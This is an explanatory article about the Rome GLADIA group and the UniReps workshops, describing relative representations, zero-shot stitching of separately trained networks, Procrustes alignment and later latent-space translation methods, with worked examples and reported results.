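# The UniReps organizers and the Rome research on latent space communication

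## The Rome group and the problem of incompatible networks

UniReps, short for Unifying Representations in Neural Models, is a series of workshops on why separately trained neural networks often come to represent the world in similar ways. The workshops took place at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Several of the organizers come from GLADIA, a research group at Sapienza University of Rome. In 2022 members of that group found a way to connect part of one trained network to part of another without training the combination. Without such a method, the combined network normally produces nonsense. They call the wider project latent space communication, which includes any method for comparing, translating or reusing the internal representations of separately trained networks.

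### The researchers

Emanuele Rodolà, a full professor of computer science at Sapienza, leads the GLADIA group (Geometry, Learning and Applied AI). According to his profile on the group's website, he held research posts in Tokyo, Munich and Lugano before joining Sapienza as an assistant professor in 2017.

The work on latent space communication began with *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022). Luca Moschella and Valentino Maiorca, both doctoral students of Rodolà's, are its joint first authors. Their co-authors were Rodolà, Marco Fumero and Antonio Norelli, all at Sapienza, and Francesco Locatello, who worked at Amazon Web Services but did this research outside that job. The paper appeared at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, in Kigali in May 2023.

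Locatello has since moved to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), near Vienna. According to ISTA's page *Postdoc Research Group Locatello*, his group there studies how to learn causal models from data, meaning models that also describe the effects of interventions. Fumero interned at Autodesk and Amazon during his doctorate in GLADIA, and GLADIA's page *Marco Fumero* now lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at ISTA. Norelli was first author of ASIF, a related method for linking image models to text models.

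Two doctoral theses, both supervised by Rodolà and Locatello, sum up the research. Moschella's *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reinterprets seven of the group's papers as attempts to solve a single problem, which he states formally for the first time. He sorts the solutions into those that map both networks' representations into a common space and those that translate directly from one network's space into the other's. Maiorca's *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, defended on 26 January 2026, covers fourteen papers and extends to reinforcement learning and brain scans. He emphasizes correspondence, arguing that knowing which items in two datasets mean the same thing reveals the structure the two networks share. He also describes this idea as the conceptual foundation of the UniReps workshops.

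The work continues at Sapienza under newer funding. Donato Crisostomi, a researcher there who has also organized UniReps, leads the model reuse part of NEXUS, a €1.5 million project, according to his biography for *Representational Alignment for Universal Spaces*.

### Latent spaces, encoders and decoders

A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label through a sequence of stages, each of which produces a list of numbers. The numbers from any one stage can be treated as coordinates. If there are 512 of them, each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the network's latent space at that stage. A cut after that stage divides the network into an encoder, E, before the cut and a decoder, D, after it, so the whole network computes D(E(x)) for an input x. Maiorca notes that one can make the cut anywhere in the network. Depending on the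 task, the decoder may output a label or a reconstruction of the original image.

Passing a whole dataset through the encoder produces a cloud of points. In a well-trained network, similar inputs lie close together, so pictures of cats form one cluster and pictures of cars another. Maiorca distinguishes intrinsic facts about the cloud, which concern how the points lie relative to one another, such as which clusters are neighbours, from extrinsic facts, which concern where the cloud sits relative to the axes. An input's absolute representation is the vector the encoder gives it in that network's own coordinates, and it mixes both kinds of facts.

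### One autoencoder, trained several times

Moschella and colleagues use an autoencoder to illustrate the problem. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle stage, the bottleneck. They trained the same autoencoder several times on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The bottleneck held only two numbers, so they could plot the latent space directly. The runs used the same data and design, and differed only in random factors such as the starting weights and the order of the images.

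The encoded digits have different coordinates in each run, but the distances between them stay approximately the same. Rotating or flipping the plot from one run would therefore make it closely match the plot from another.

Maiorca extends the two-dimensional toy case to a high-dimensional latent space and five training runs. To plot these spaces he used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. The clusters appeared in almost identical configurations when he computed those directions separately for each run, but when he used the first run's directions for all five, the other four were badly misaligned. This is what one would expect if the clouds were rotated copies of each other, because the PCA axes turn with the cloud. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the plots show only the directions of greatest spread,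 and the remaining dimensions could still differ.

An encoder that rotates its output, together with a decoder that first undoes the rotation, computes exactly the same function as the original pair. As long as the neighbouring layers can absorb the rotation, both versions get the same score in training, so the orientation a network ends up with depends on chance. Moschella and colleagues likewise observe that infinitely many arrangements satisfy the same constraints on which inputs should be similar.

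This matters only when someone wants to reuse part of a network. A decoder's weights fit the layout its own encoder learned, and another training run may have put the sevens where that encoder put the ones. On MNIST, ordinary autoencoders in the founding paper reconstructed images with a mean squared error of 0.66. When the researchers paired the encoder from one run with the decoder from another, the error rose to 97.79.

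### What a rotation leaves alone

The founding paper describes the relation between runs in terms of angles. Draw each latent vector as an arrow from the origin. The angle θ between two arrows a and b follows from

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. An angle-preserving transformation is a rotation, a reflection or a uniform rescaling, or some combination of them. Rotating or reflecting all the arrows together changes neither the dot products nor the lengths. Stretching every arrow by a factor s multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by s², which cancels.

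The arrows from the origin to (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. A quarter turn takes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and doubling their length then gives (0, 2) and (−2, 2). All the coordinates have changed, but the angle is still 45 degrees. Shifting the original two points up by one unit, to (1, 1) and (1, 2), preserves the distance between them but reduces the angle seen from the origin to about 18 degrees. Moschella and colleagues deal with shifts by pointing out that networks commonly include normalization steps that centre the latent space on the origin.

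The paper calls it a "core assumption" that the latent spaces from separate training runs differ by an angle-preserving transformation, and defends this with experiments while granting that it might seem too restrictive. It suggests that the assumption might hold because training favours solutions that generalize, and these give similar inputs similar representations, but it acknowledges that the field lacks strong theoretical justification for the similarity. Moschella (2022) made a stronger claim in the public announcement, writing that "distinct neural networks learn intrinsically equivalent latent spaces". His thesis is somewhat more cautious and limits the similarity to the region of the latent space that the data occupy, so it cannot be expected to hold for inputs unlike the training data.

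Networks of different designs can also produce representations of different sizes. If one encoder produces 512 numbers per picture and another 2,048, no rotation maps the first space onto the second. But the angle between two encoded pictures is a single number in both networks, so one can still compare it across them.

### Earlier attempts at comparing and joining networks

As far as Moschella and colleagues know, the blogger and researcher Chris Olah was the first to notice this behaviour. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) pointed out that every training run gives a new representation, and two runs may differ in ways that don't matter: "The representation could be rotated or flipped." He wanted a standard form without such differences, so he proposed replacing the coordinates with a table of the distances between every pair of data points, since two representations have the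 same distances exactly when a transformation such as a rotation or flip relates them. He then flattened each table into one long vector and plotted many networks as points on a single map. The method needs the same data points in every network. It allows networks to be compared, but a decoder cannot run on the tables because each one describes a whole dataset at once.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, at Oxford, had meanwhile tried swapping parts between networks. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), they joined the early layers of other networks to the later layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. They called the combined convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "Franken-CNNs". When the parts were joined directly, the top guess was wrong on more than 99% of test images, compared with 43% for AlexNet. They then inserted a stitching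 layer, a set of linear filters, between the two parts and trained it on labelled images to make the combined network classify correctly.

This repaired most of the damage. With early layers from a network trained on the same images as AlexNet, the error was 43% when they cut after the first convolutional layer, 46% after the fourth and 50% after the fifth. With early layers from a network trained to recognize places, it was 43%, 54% and 65%. Early layers therefore seem nearly interchangeable, while later ones are more specific to the task. The experiment does not establish that the networks share a geometry, because a trained linear layer can stretch and mix directions in ways that a rotation cannot. The method also requires labelled data and a new round of training for every pair of networks.

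Later researchers used stitching mainly to compare networks' representations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used it to test claims such as the idea that good networks learn similar representations. According to Maiorca, they found that one simple stitching layer is often enough to connect networks of the same design, even when one was trained with labels and the other without them. Adrián Csiszárik and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both groups still trained the stitching layer, and the method worked best when the architectures were alike. Michael Gygli, Jasper Uijlings and Vittorio Ferrari (2021) instead tried to make components compatible while training them, which does not help with networks that have already been trained.

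Researchers on language had come closest to doing without training. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, in such a way that words with related meanings lie near each other. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a linear map, learned from a small bilingual dictionary, could carry the word vectors of one language onto those of another. Chao Xing and colleagues restricted the map in 2015 to rotations and reflections. Finding the best such map is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Put the vectors of the paired words in the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and look for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

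‖XR − Y‖,

that is, the total mismatch after the rotation. The answer comes from a standard matrix factorization (if XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then R = UVᵀ), with no gradual training at all.

Procrustes alignment requires that both spaces have the same number of dimensions, that a rotation or reflection maps one to the other reasonably well, and that somebody supplies matching pairs. Each pair of spaces also needs a separate map. In 2018, Guillaume Lample and colleagues removed the need for a dictionary by inferring the matching pairs from the data. In 2020, Ivan Vulić and colleagues examined when the assumption that the spaces have matching shapes fails.

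Researchers had also applied the technique to image networks before the Rome paper. Maiorca reports that Csiszárik and colleagues used Procrustes to align the later layers of networks with different starting weights, and that it worked as well as an unrestricted linear map. This is good independent support for the Rome group's assumption, at least for networks of one design. Moschella and colleagues went further. They described each input by its similarities to a fixed set of examples, without fitting a map between the networks.

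### Did the idea come from 3D shapes?

This way of thinking probably came from the group's earlier work on matching shapes. Two scans of the same person in different poses have different coordinates everywhere, but the distance along the skin from wrist to elbow hardly changes. Matching points between the scans relies on quantities like this distance. Rodolà had worked on this problem for years, and Sapienza University of Rome's *Emanuele Rodola'* lists papers from 2019 on shape correspondence and on functional maps, a technique that matches shapes by translating functions defined on one surface into functions on the other.

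His European Research Council grant, SPECGEO, was on the same subject. It ran from September 2018 to August 2024 and was worth €1,434,000, according to *Spectral geometric methods in practice*, its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The project aimed to make spectral methods work on incomplete and corrupted data and across different types of data. These methods describe a shape through something like its natural patterns of vibration. The founding paper acknowledges this grant. The younger authors had the same background. Moschella published on matching and combining 3D shapes in 2021 and 2022, and Fumero's *Representation learning through the lens of geometry* described a doctoral project split between 3D data and representation learning.

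So the habit of looking for what stays the same when coordinates change very probably came from shape analysis, but the method itself is harder to trace there. The founding paper uses no spectral technique, and its discussion of related work covers attention, prototypes, kernel methods and optimal transport, but not 3D shapes. In his acknowledgments, Moschella traces the whole direction to "playful observations at the laboratory". The grant's final report on CORDIS likewise describes the advance into machine learning as a secondary goal that grew beyond its planned role. A shape-matching tool was not transferred directly until two years after the founding paper, when *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero and Pegoraro, 2024) applied functional maps to the latent spaces of neural networks.

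## Relative representations, the founding paper of 2023

Moschella and colleagues wanted a description of each input that would be the same regardless of which training run produced the encoder. ICLR selected their paper for an oral presentation and placed it in the top 5%.

### How the method works

The method starts with a set of inputs called anchors, usually picked at random from the training data. The encoder turns each anchor into a latent vector, which gives a₁, a₂, …, a_K. For any other input, with latent vector x, one calculates the cosine of the angle between x and each anchor (the cosine similarity) and lists the results in a fixed order:

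r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)).

This list is the input's relative representation, and the decoder receives it in place of x. The calculation has no learned parameters. The list has K entries whether the encoder produces 384 numbers or 1,280, so encoders of different sizes can feed the same decoder.

The decoder then learns its task from these lists. In some experiments the researchers trained the encoder and decoder together, with the similarity calculation between them. In others they froze a pretrained encoder and trained only a classifier. To swap in a second encoder, one passes the same anchors through it, calculates the new lists and feeds them to the existing decoder. This is zero-shot stitching, because neither part gets any further training. It works only if the decoder was trained on relative representations rather than absolute ones.

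### A worked example

For example, a two-dimensional latent space might have anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an input at x = (3, 4). The input's vector has length 5 and both anchors have length 1, so its cosine similarities to the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, and its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose another training run produces the same space turned 90 degrees anticlockwise and doubled in size. The input is now at (−8, 6) and the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The dot products are 12 and 16, the lengths multiply to 20 in both cases, and the result is (0.6, 0.8) again.

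Shifting the original three vectors by (1, 0) instead moves the input to (4, 4) and the anchors to (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the relative representation becomes about (0.71, 1.0). The input and the second anchor now point in the same direction, so the method treats them as identical. Moschella and colleagues therefore state their guarantee only for latent spaces centred by normalization. Subtracting the average latent vector from every vector would also remove a shift, but the published formula omits this step.

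Uneven stretching also changes the similarities. Doubling only the horizontal coordinates of the original vectors gives (0.83, 0.55). The researchers say networks that generalize well can usually handle small distortions. They also tried grouping nearby latent vectors before calculating similarities, which brought two sets of word vectors closer together, but they left this for future work.

### What the mathematics guarantees

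If two latent spaces differ only by an angle-preserving transformation, their relative representations are identical by construction. The method depends on the latent spaces of real training runs differing in roughly this way, which is an empirical question.

An earlier abstract referred to the distances between encoded inputs, while the published one says that the angles between them do not change. These claims differ because a uniform rescaling changes distances but not angles, while a shift changes angles but not distances. In his thesis, Moschella says only that the angles "often remain consistent".

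There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Most networks apply a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each number in a layer separately. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), a later analysis of the method's geometry, the only symmetries of common activation functions are reorderings of the numbers and uneven rescalings. The guarantee therefore covers reordering, which preserves angles, but not uneven rescaling, which can change them.

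A relative representation can also lose information the decoder needs. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same relative representation because cosine similarity ignores length. With too few anchors, differences in direction can be lost too. If the only anchor is (1, 0), then (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same representation. Maiorca lists this loss of information as one of the method's limits.

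### Parallel and out-of-domain anchors

Two encoders that take different kinds of input cannot process the same anchors. An English encoder and a Spanish one need parallel anchors, such as English reviews paired with their Spanish translations, and a few hundred pairs are enough. The fifth number in an English review's list is its similarity to the fifth English anchor, and the fifth number in a Spanish review's list is its similarity to that anchor's translation.

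Anchors can also come from outside the task's data. Moschella and colleagues call these out-of-domain anchors. For example, they used sentences from Wikipedia as anchors when classifying product reviews. The encoder only has to represent the anchors sensibly, which a general language model can do for most text.

### Do the representations match?

The first experiment, which used no decoder, compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different text. The researchers took about 20,000 words that appear in both, picked 300 at random as anchors and converted both sets to relative representations. They then took each word's vector from one set and found its ten nearest neighbours in each set. The number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists averaged 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, which corresponds to five or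 six shared neighbours out of ten. The 2023 paper describes the 0.34 as an exact match 34% of the time, an error Maiorca corrects in his thesis.

The researchers also checked how highly each word ranked among its counterpart's neighbours. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. With the original coordinates, both the overlap and the rank score were zero. This baseline is very easy to beat, since nobody would expect the raw coordinates of two unrelated spaces to agree. A comparison with Procrustes alignment would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

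The same test gave much worse results on images. The researchers compared two vision transformers, ViT-base and ViT-small, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 500 anchors. The overlap was only 0.11 and the mean reciprocal rank 0.27 to 0.30, even though the two relative representations of an image had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The relative representations of all the images are probably much alike, which would make a high cosine similarity easy to get. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for this in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, where the entries in these lists had a standard deviation of just 0.067 for ViT-base and ViT-small.

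The choice of anchors made little difference for words. Farthest-point sampling, which picks anchors that lie far apart, scored 0.34 and 0.41 on overlap, almost the same as random selection. Choosing from the most frequent words lowered the scores to as little as 0.27 and 0.35. On CIFAR-10, farthest-point sampling helped more, raising the mean reciprocal rank to between 0.37 and 0.39.

### Similarity as a sign of accuracy

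If good networks end up with similar latent spaces, a network's similarity to a good one should indicate how good it is. Moschella and colleagues tested this on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to one of seven subjects. They trained one accurate reference model and about 2,000 others, varying the random seed, training time, number of layers, optimizer and several other settings. All the models were trained on absolute representations. The researchers then converted each latent space to relative representations using the same 300 anchors and measured its average cosine similarity to the reference.

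More accurate models tended to be more similar to the reference, and this also held during training. The mean correlation between similarity and performance was 0.955. The researchers excluded models whose validation accuracy never reached 0.5, so the correlation doesn't cover complete failures. The measure needs no labels once a good reference model has been trained.

### Rebuilding images with another network's decoder

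Training on relative representations lowers performance only slightly in ordinary classification. On three of the four image datasets tested, the score fell by less than 0.2 points, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 68.9 to 66.7. On three citation networks, including Cora, the difference was at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For reconstruction, they trained autoencoders on four image datasets, with five random seeds each, and paired encoders and decoders from different seeds. Both the latent vectors and the relative representations had 500 entries. These stitched autoencoders had a mean squared error, averaged over the datasets, of 100.56 with absolute representations and 8.16 with relative ones. Maiorca gives the unit as thousandths, which also applies to the MNIST errors mentioned earlier.

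The stitched images look almost the same as those from unstitched networks, but the improvement is smaller than the paper's "up to two orders of magnitude". In his thesis, Maiorca puts it at 5 to 35 times. Even without stitching, relative autoencoders had a higher average error than ordinary ones (2.78 against 1.58). On CIFAR-100, the stitched error was 18.03 with a standard deviation of 12.46, so some pairs must have worked far better than others.

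The researchers repeated the test with variational autoencoders, whose training also pushes the latent vectors into a regular shape. Switching from absolute to relative representations reduced the stitched error from 91.27 to 14.97. With absolute representations, these networks turned the wrong coordinates into plausible pictures of something other than the input.

### Reviews in other languages

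Moschella and colleagues tested whether a classifier could label text in languages it was not trained on. They used Amazon product reviews in English, Spanish, French and Japanese, sorted into positive and negative, with a separate pretrained encoder for each language. They trained the classifier on English reviews and tested it on reviews in the other languages, using either machine-translated reviews or 768 parallel Wikipedia sentences as anchors. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

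| Encoder used with the English classifier | Absolute | Relative, translated anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The Spanish result is impressive for a classifier that was never trained on Spanish reviews. The Japanese result is much weaker, as guessing between two options would score about 50. In some cases the Wikipedia anchors did nearly as well as the translated ones, so the anchors need not resemble the reviews.

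One result in the full set of language pairs is an exception to the paper's claim that absolute representations always perform at about chance level. A classifier trained on Japanese scored 66.5 on French reviews with absolute representations. With relative representations, it scored 63.9 using Wikipedia anchors and 76.5 using translated anchors.

An established alternative was XLM-R, a single model trained on many languages, so its representations are already compatible. On a harder version of the task, predicting one to five stars, an English classifier using XLM-R's absolute representations scored 59.6 on Spanish reviews, while stitching separate English and Spanish encoders gave 51.7. Converting XLM-R's representations to relative ones lowered the English classifier's score on Spanish to 52.8 and a Japanese classifier's score on English from 59.5 to 39.5. The method is therefore most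 useful when separate encoders already exist and nobody wants to replace them.

### Swapping language models of different designs

The researchers next kept the language fixed and swapped between four pretrained English encoders: ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. TREC is a set of questions sorted by type, and DBpedia contains short descriptions sorted by topic. The ± figures are standard deviations.

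| Task | Absolute, own encoder | Absolute, swapped | Relative, own encoder | Relative, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 6 types | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 ± 5.4 |
| DBpedia, 14 topics | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 ± 21.1 |
| Amazon, 2 classes | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 ± 7.3 |
| Amazon, 5 classes | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 ± 7.2 |

Relative representations beat absolute ones by a wide margin on every task, but they are not reliable. On DBpedia, a mean of 80.5 with a standard deviation of 21 points suggests that some combinations worked almost perfectly and others failed badly. Moschella and colleagues do not break the figure down by pair of encoders, so readers can't tell which pairs to avoid. On five-class reviews, swapping encoders lowered the score by about a third.

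### Image classifiers

For images they used four pretrained encoders. Three were vision transformers: ViT-base, ViT-small and a hybrid that combines a transformer with a ResNet, an older type of network. The fourth, RexNet, is a convolutional network. The tasks were CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the scores for a decoder trained on ViT-base's relative representations.

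| Encoder used with the ViT-base decoder | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 91.9 | 78.9 |
| ViT-small | 84.3 | 48.3 |
| Hybrid ViT | 81.4 | 44.7 |
| RexNet | 76.8 | 30.8 |

With absolute representations, the hybrid scored 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.07 on ImageNet. The other two could not be connected because their vectors have different lengths.

The twelve swaps among the four encoders average about 75 on CIFAR-100 and 46 on ImageNet, compared with 88 and 77 when the same decoders use their own encoders. The drop is larger on ImageNet, presumably because telling 1,000 classes apart requires a much closer match between latent spaces than sorting CIFAR-100 images into 20 groups.

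Moschella and colleagues suggest that the number of anchors is part of the problem. RexNet's vectors have 1,280 entries, more than the number of anchors, and on CIFAR-100 the largest drops occurred with decoders trained on RexNet. But a RexNet decoder paired with its own encoder scored 72.6 on ImageNet using relative representations and 73.8 using absolute ones, so the anchors kept nearly all the information it needed. A bigger problem is more likely to be that RexNet arranges images differently from the transformers.

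The number of anchors generally matters. On CIFAR-100, with the encoder kept fixed, adding anchors always improved accuracy. On Cora, where the researchers also trained the encoder, more anchors did not always help, and some models collapsed. Training with more anchors also requires more computation. The researchers list several open questions, including how to choose anchors, whether to use other similarity functions or distances along the surface where the data lie, and stitching at several layers.

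### Later tests of the same method

Other researchers have since measured the original method independently by using it as a baseline. Svendsen and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, used 300 random anchors and cosine similarity. On two-class Amazon reviews in five languages, stitched classifiers scored between 67 and 81, compared with 86 to 92 for classifiers used with their own encoder. These results broadly confirm the 2023 finding.

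Their image results are harder to reconcile with it. On CIFAR-100 they got 53 for a RexNet encoder with a ViT-base classifier and 78 for the reverse combination, while the 2023 paper reported 77 and 55, respectively. The two pairs of numbers nearly match if one is swapped, so one of the papers may have reversed the encoder and decoder labels. If the mistake is in the 2023 paper, the RexNet rows above describe a ViT-base encoder with a RexNet decoder.

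*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. With the original method, stitched image models averaged 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 78% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet, but only 38% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The worst result so far involves small language models. Svendsen and colleagues passed sentences through GPT-2, a larger version of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma, and checked whether a sentence's relative representation in one model was closest to that of the same sentence in another. This was true in fewer than 2% of cases for eleven of the twelve model pairings, and in about 10% for the other. They attribute this to cosine similarity, which works poorly on the shifted and unevenly stretched latent spaces common in transformers. A different similarity function and learned anchors brought every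 pairing above 80%, so the models do seem to share some structure.

The Rome group's own later tests also count against the core assumption that training runs differ mainly by rotations and rescalings, even for networks that differ only in their random seed. Maiorca describes an experiment in which the researchers trained several types of autoencoder five times each and replaced the cosine with other measures, such as ordinary distance. If the assumption held, the cosine should have given the best match throughout. Instead, the best measure depended on both the type of autoencoder and the dataset.

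## Later methods for translating between networks

Most existing decoders take ordinary latent vectors, so they must be retrained to work with relative representations. The Rome group removed this requirement within a year. Later papers replaced cosine similarity and reduced the number of matching anchors.

### Mapping one latent space onto another

In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) returned to the older idea of fitting a map between two latent spaces. The map converts vectors from the first network's encoder into the second network's coordinates, so the second network's original decoder can process them.

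The method still needs parallel anchors. The anchors' latent vectors form the rows of a matrix X for the first network and Y for the second. If one network's vectors have fewer dimensions, the researchers pad them with zeros. They also standardize each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 across the anchors. The simplest version then uses orthogonal Procrustes alignment to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes ‖XR − Y‖.

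Since R does not change lengths,

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is orthogonal too, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives R = UVᵀ.

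For example, suppose two anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network and at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the second. X is the identity matrix, so XᵀY = Y. Y is already a quarter turn, so R = Y. An input at (3, 4) goes to 3 × (0, 1) + 4 × (−1, 0) = (−4, 3). If the second anchor were at (−2, 0) in the second network, R would be the same, because a rotation cannot stretch one direction more than another. An unrestricted linear map would fit both anchors exactly and send (3, 4) to (−8, 3).

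The researchers compared this orthogonal map with a linear map fitted by least squares and an affine map fitted by gradient descent. An affine map is a linear map plus a shift. They tested the maps on pretrained image and language encoders with simple linear classifiers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Own encoder | Relative | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
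| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 80 | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 76 | 30 | 71 | 62 | 68 |
| MNIST | 96 | 50 | 91 | 89 | 94 |
| TREC | 87 | 36 | 79 | 74 | 82 |
| DBpedia | 78 | 16 | 66 | 62 | 66 |

Direct translation loses only a few points on most of the image tasks, but its lead over relative representations is probably smaller than the table suggests. The founding paper reported scores of about 76 on TREC and 80 on DBpedia after swapping encoders, far above the 36 and 16 in the table. The later experiment used more encoders and a simpler classifier, which may explain part of the difference.

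Mapping networks directly to each other takes one map per pair, or 45 maps for ten networks, while relative representations need only one conversion per network. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024). They convert a vector to its relative representation using the first network's anchors, then invert the calculation using the second network's anchors, which gives a vector the second decoder can use. Cosine similarity discards a vector's length, so they have to assume that rescaling a decoder's input doesn't change its answer. According to Maiorca, classifiers are 3 to 20 points less accurate with translated vectors than with vectors from their own encoder.

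### Measures other than cosine similarity

Euclidean distance, unlike cosine similarity, changes when a space is rescaled but not when it is shifted. To avoid choosing between them, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, calculated a separate relative representation with each of four measures: cosine similarity, Euclidean distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences and the largest of those differences. They then normalized the four representations and combined them, usually by passing each through a small trained network and adding the results.

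Besides the autoencoder experiment, they tested twelve pretrained image and language models, and again no single measure always worked best. On CIFAR-10, the best measure depended on the model's design, and even the number of anchors could change which measure was best. Combining all four measures gave the best stitching performance without having to know the right one in advance.

In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Hanlin Yu, Marco Fumero and colleagues measured the distance between two latent vectors by how much the decoder's output changes between them. They draw a straight line from an input's latent vector to an anchor's, pass several points along it through the decoder and add up the changes in the output. If another network stretches its latent space, its decoder has to compensate, so the total should stay about the same.

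Pretrained encoders often come without a suitable decoder, so the researchers trained small ones. One kind, trained to tell individual training images apart, raised the mean reciprocal rank for finding the same ImageNet picture in another model from 0.22 to 0.57. The other kind, an ordinary classifier, raised stitching accuracy from 78% to 87% on CIFAR-100 and from 38% to 59% on house numbers. But on ImageNet, cosine similarity still gave the best stitching accuracy, at 55% against 50% and 48% with the two kinds of decoder. The classifier version is also less useful in practice than its scores suggest, because it requires a trained classifier for every encoder, and anyone who has one can already classify images without stitching.

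Svendsen and colleagues changed both the anchors and the measure. Each anchor is a weighted average of many real examples, so the quirks of individual examples tend to cancel out, and the weights are the same in every network. They learn the weights by rewarding anchors that cover the data well and don't duplicate one another. When several encoders are available for training, they also reward weights that give the same input similar lists across encoders.

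Their measure, the whitened inner product, is

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average latent vector and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how far the vectors spread in each direction. Suppose a second network's vectors are Mx + b, for some invertible matrix M and shift b. Subtracting the average removes b. The covariance matrix becomes MSMᵀ, and its inverse cancels the M on either side. The measure therefore ignores any invertible linear map as well as any shift, although in practice this holds only approximately because the researchers adjust S to make it more stable.

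With this method, a classifier trained on German reviews scored 92.2 on French ones, compared with 67.4 using random anchors and cosine similarity. A French classifier using ordinary latent vectors scored 93.8. But the original method was the only relative baseline, so the experiments do not show whether this works better than fitting a map directly.

### Working with few anchors or none

Parallel anchors can be hard to collect when the networks process different languages or types of data. Fumero and Pegoraro addressed this with latent functional maps, which extend a handful of known pairs to thousands.

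They take a few thousand points from each latent space and link each point to its 300 nearest neighbours. The resulting graph has natural patterns of variation, rather like the vibration patterns of a drum, and the researchers keep the 50 that vary most slowly. Any quantity with a value at each point, such as the distance to a certain anchor, is then roughly a weighted sum of these patterns. The distances to one anchor give 50 weights in the first space, and the distances to its counterpart give 50 in the second. The method looks for a matrix C that converts the first set of weights into the second for every anchor, by minimizing

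‖CA − B‖²

plus penalty terms, where A and B hold the weights for the two spaces. From C one can work out which points in the two graphs correspond, and these extra pairs are enough to fit an ordinary Procrustes map.

The researchers tested latent functional maps on the FastText and Word2Vec word vectors. With five anchors, the method's mean reciprocal rank was 0.99, compared with 0.01 for both relative representations and Procrustes alone. With two anchors, latent functional maps also scored 0.01. With 300, Procrustes alone reached 0.97 and relative representations 0.90, so the advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers gave the method only five of the word pairs, but the test was still fairly easy in one respect because both graphs contained the same 2,000 words.

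The results on photographs of 200 bird species were much weaker. With five anchors the score was 0.05, and with 50 it was 0.24, compared with 0.06 for Procrustes. In stitching experiments, too, the method helped most with up to about 50 anchors. The researchers got strong results when they used class labels in place of anchors. Maiorca reports that another of the group's methods, which finds more anchors from a small starting set, does about as well as the original with a tenth as many known pairs.

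Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, used no pairs at all. They scale every latent vector to length 1, so that each network's points lie on a sphere. Starting from a random rotation, they gradually turn one set of points until its crowded regions land on the crowded regions of the other. The score they maximize is the average, over all pairs of points from the two spaces, of

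exp(−θ²/2σ²),

where θ is the angle between the two points and σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. A bad starting rotation can lead to a false match, so they run the search 50 times and keep the result with the highest score.

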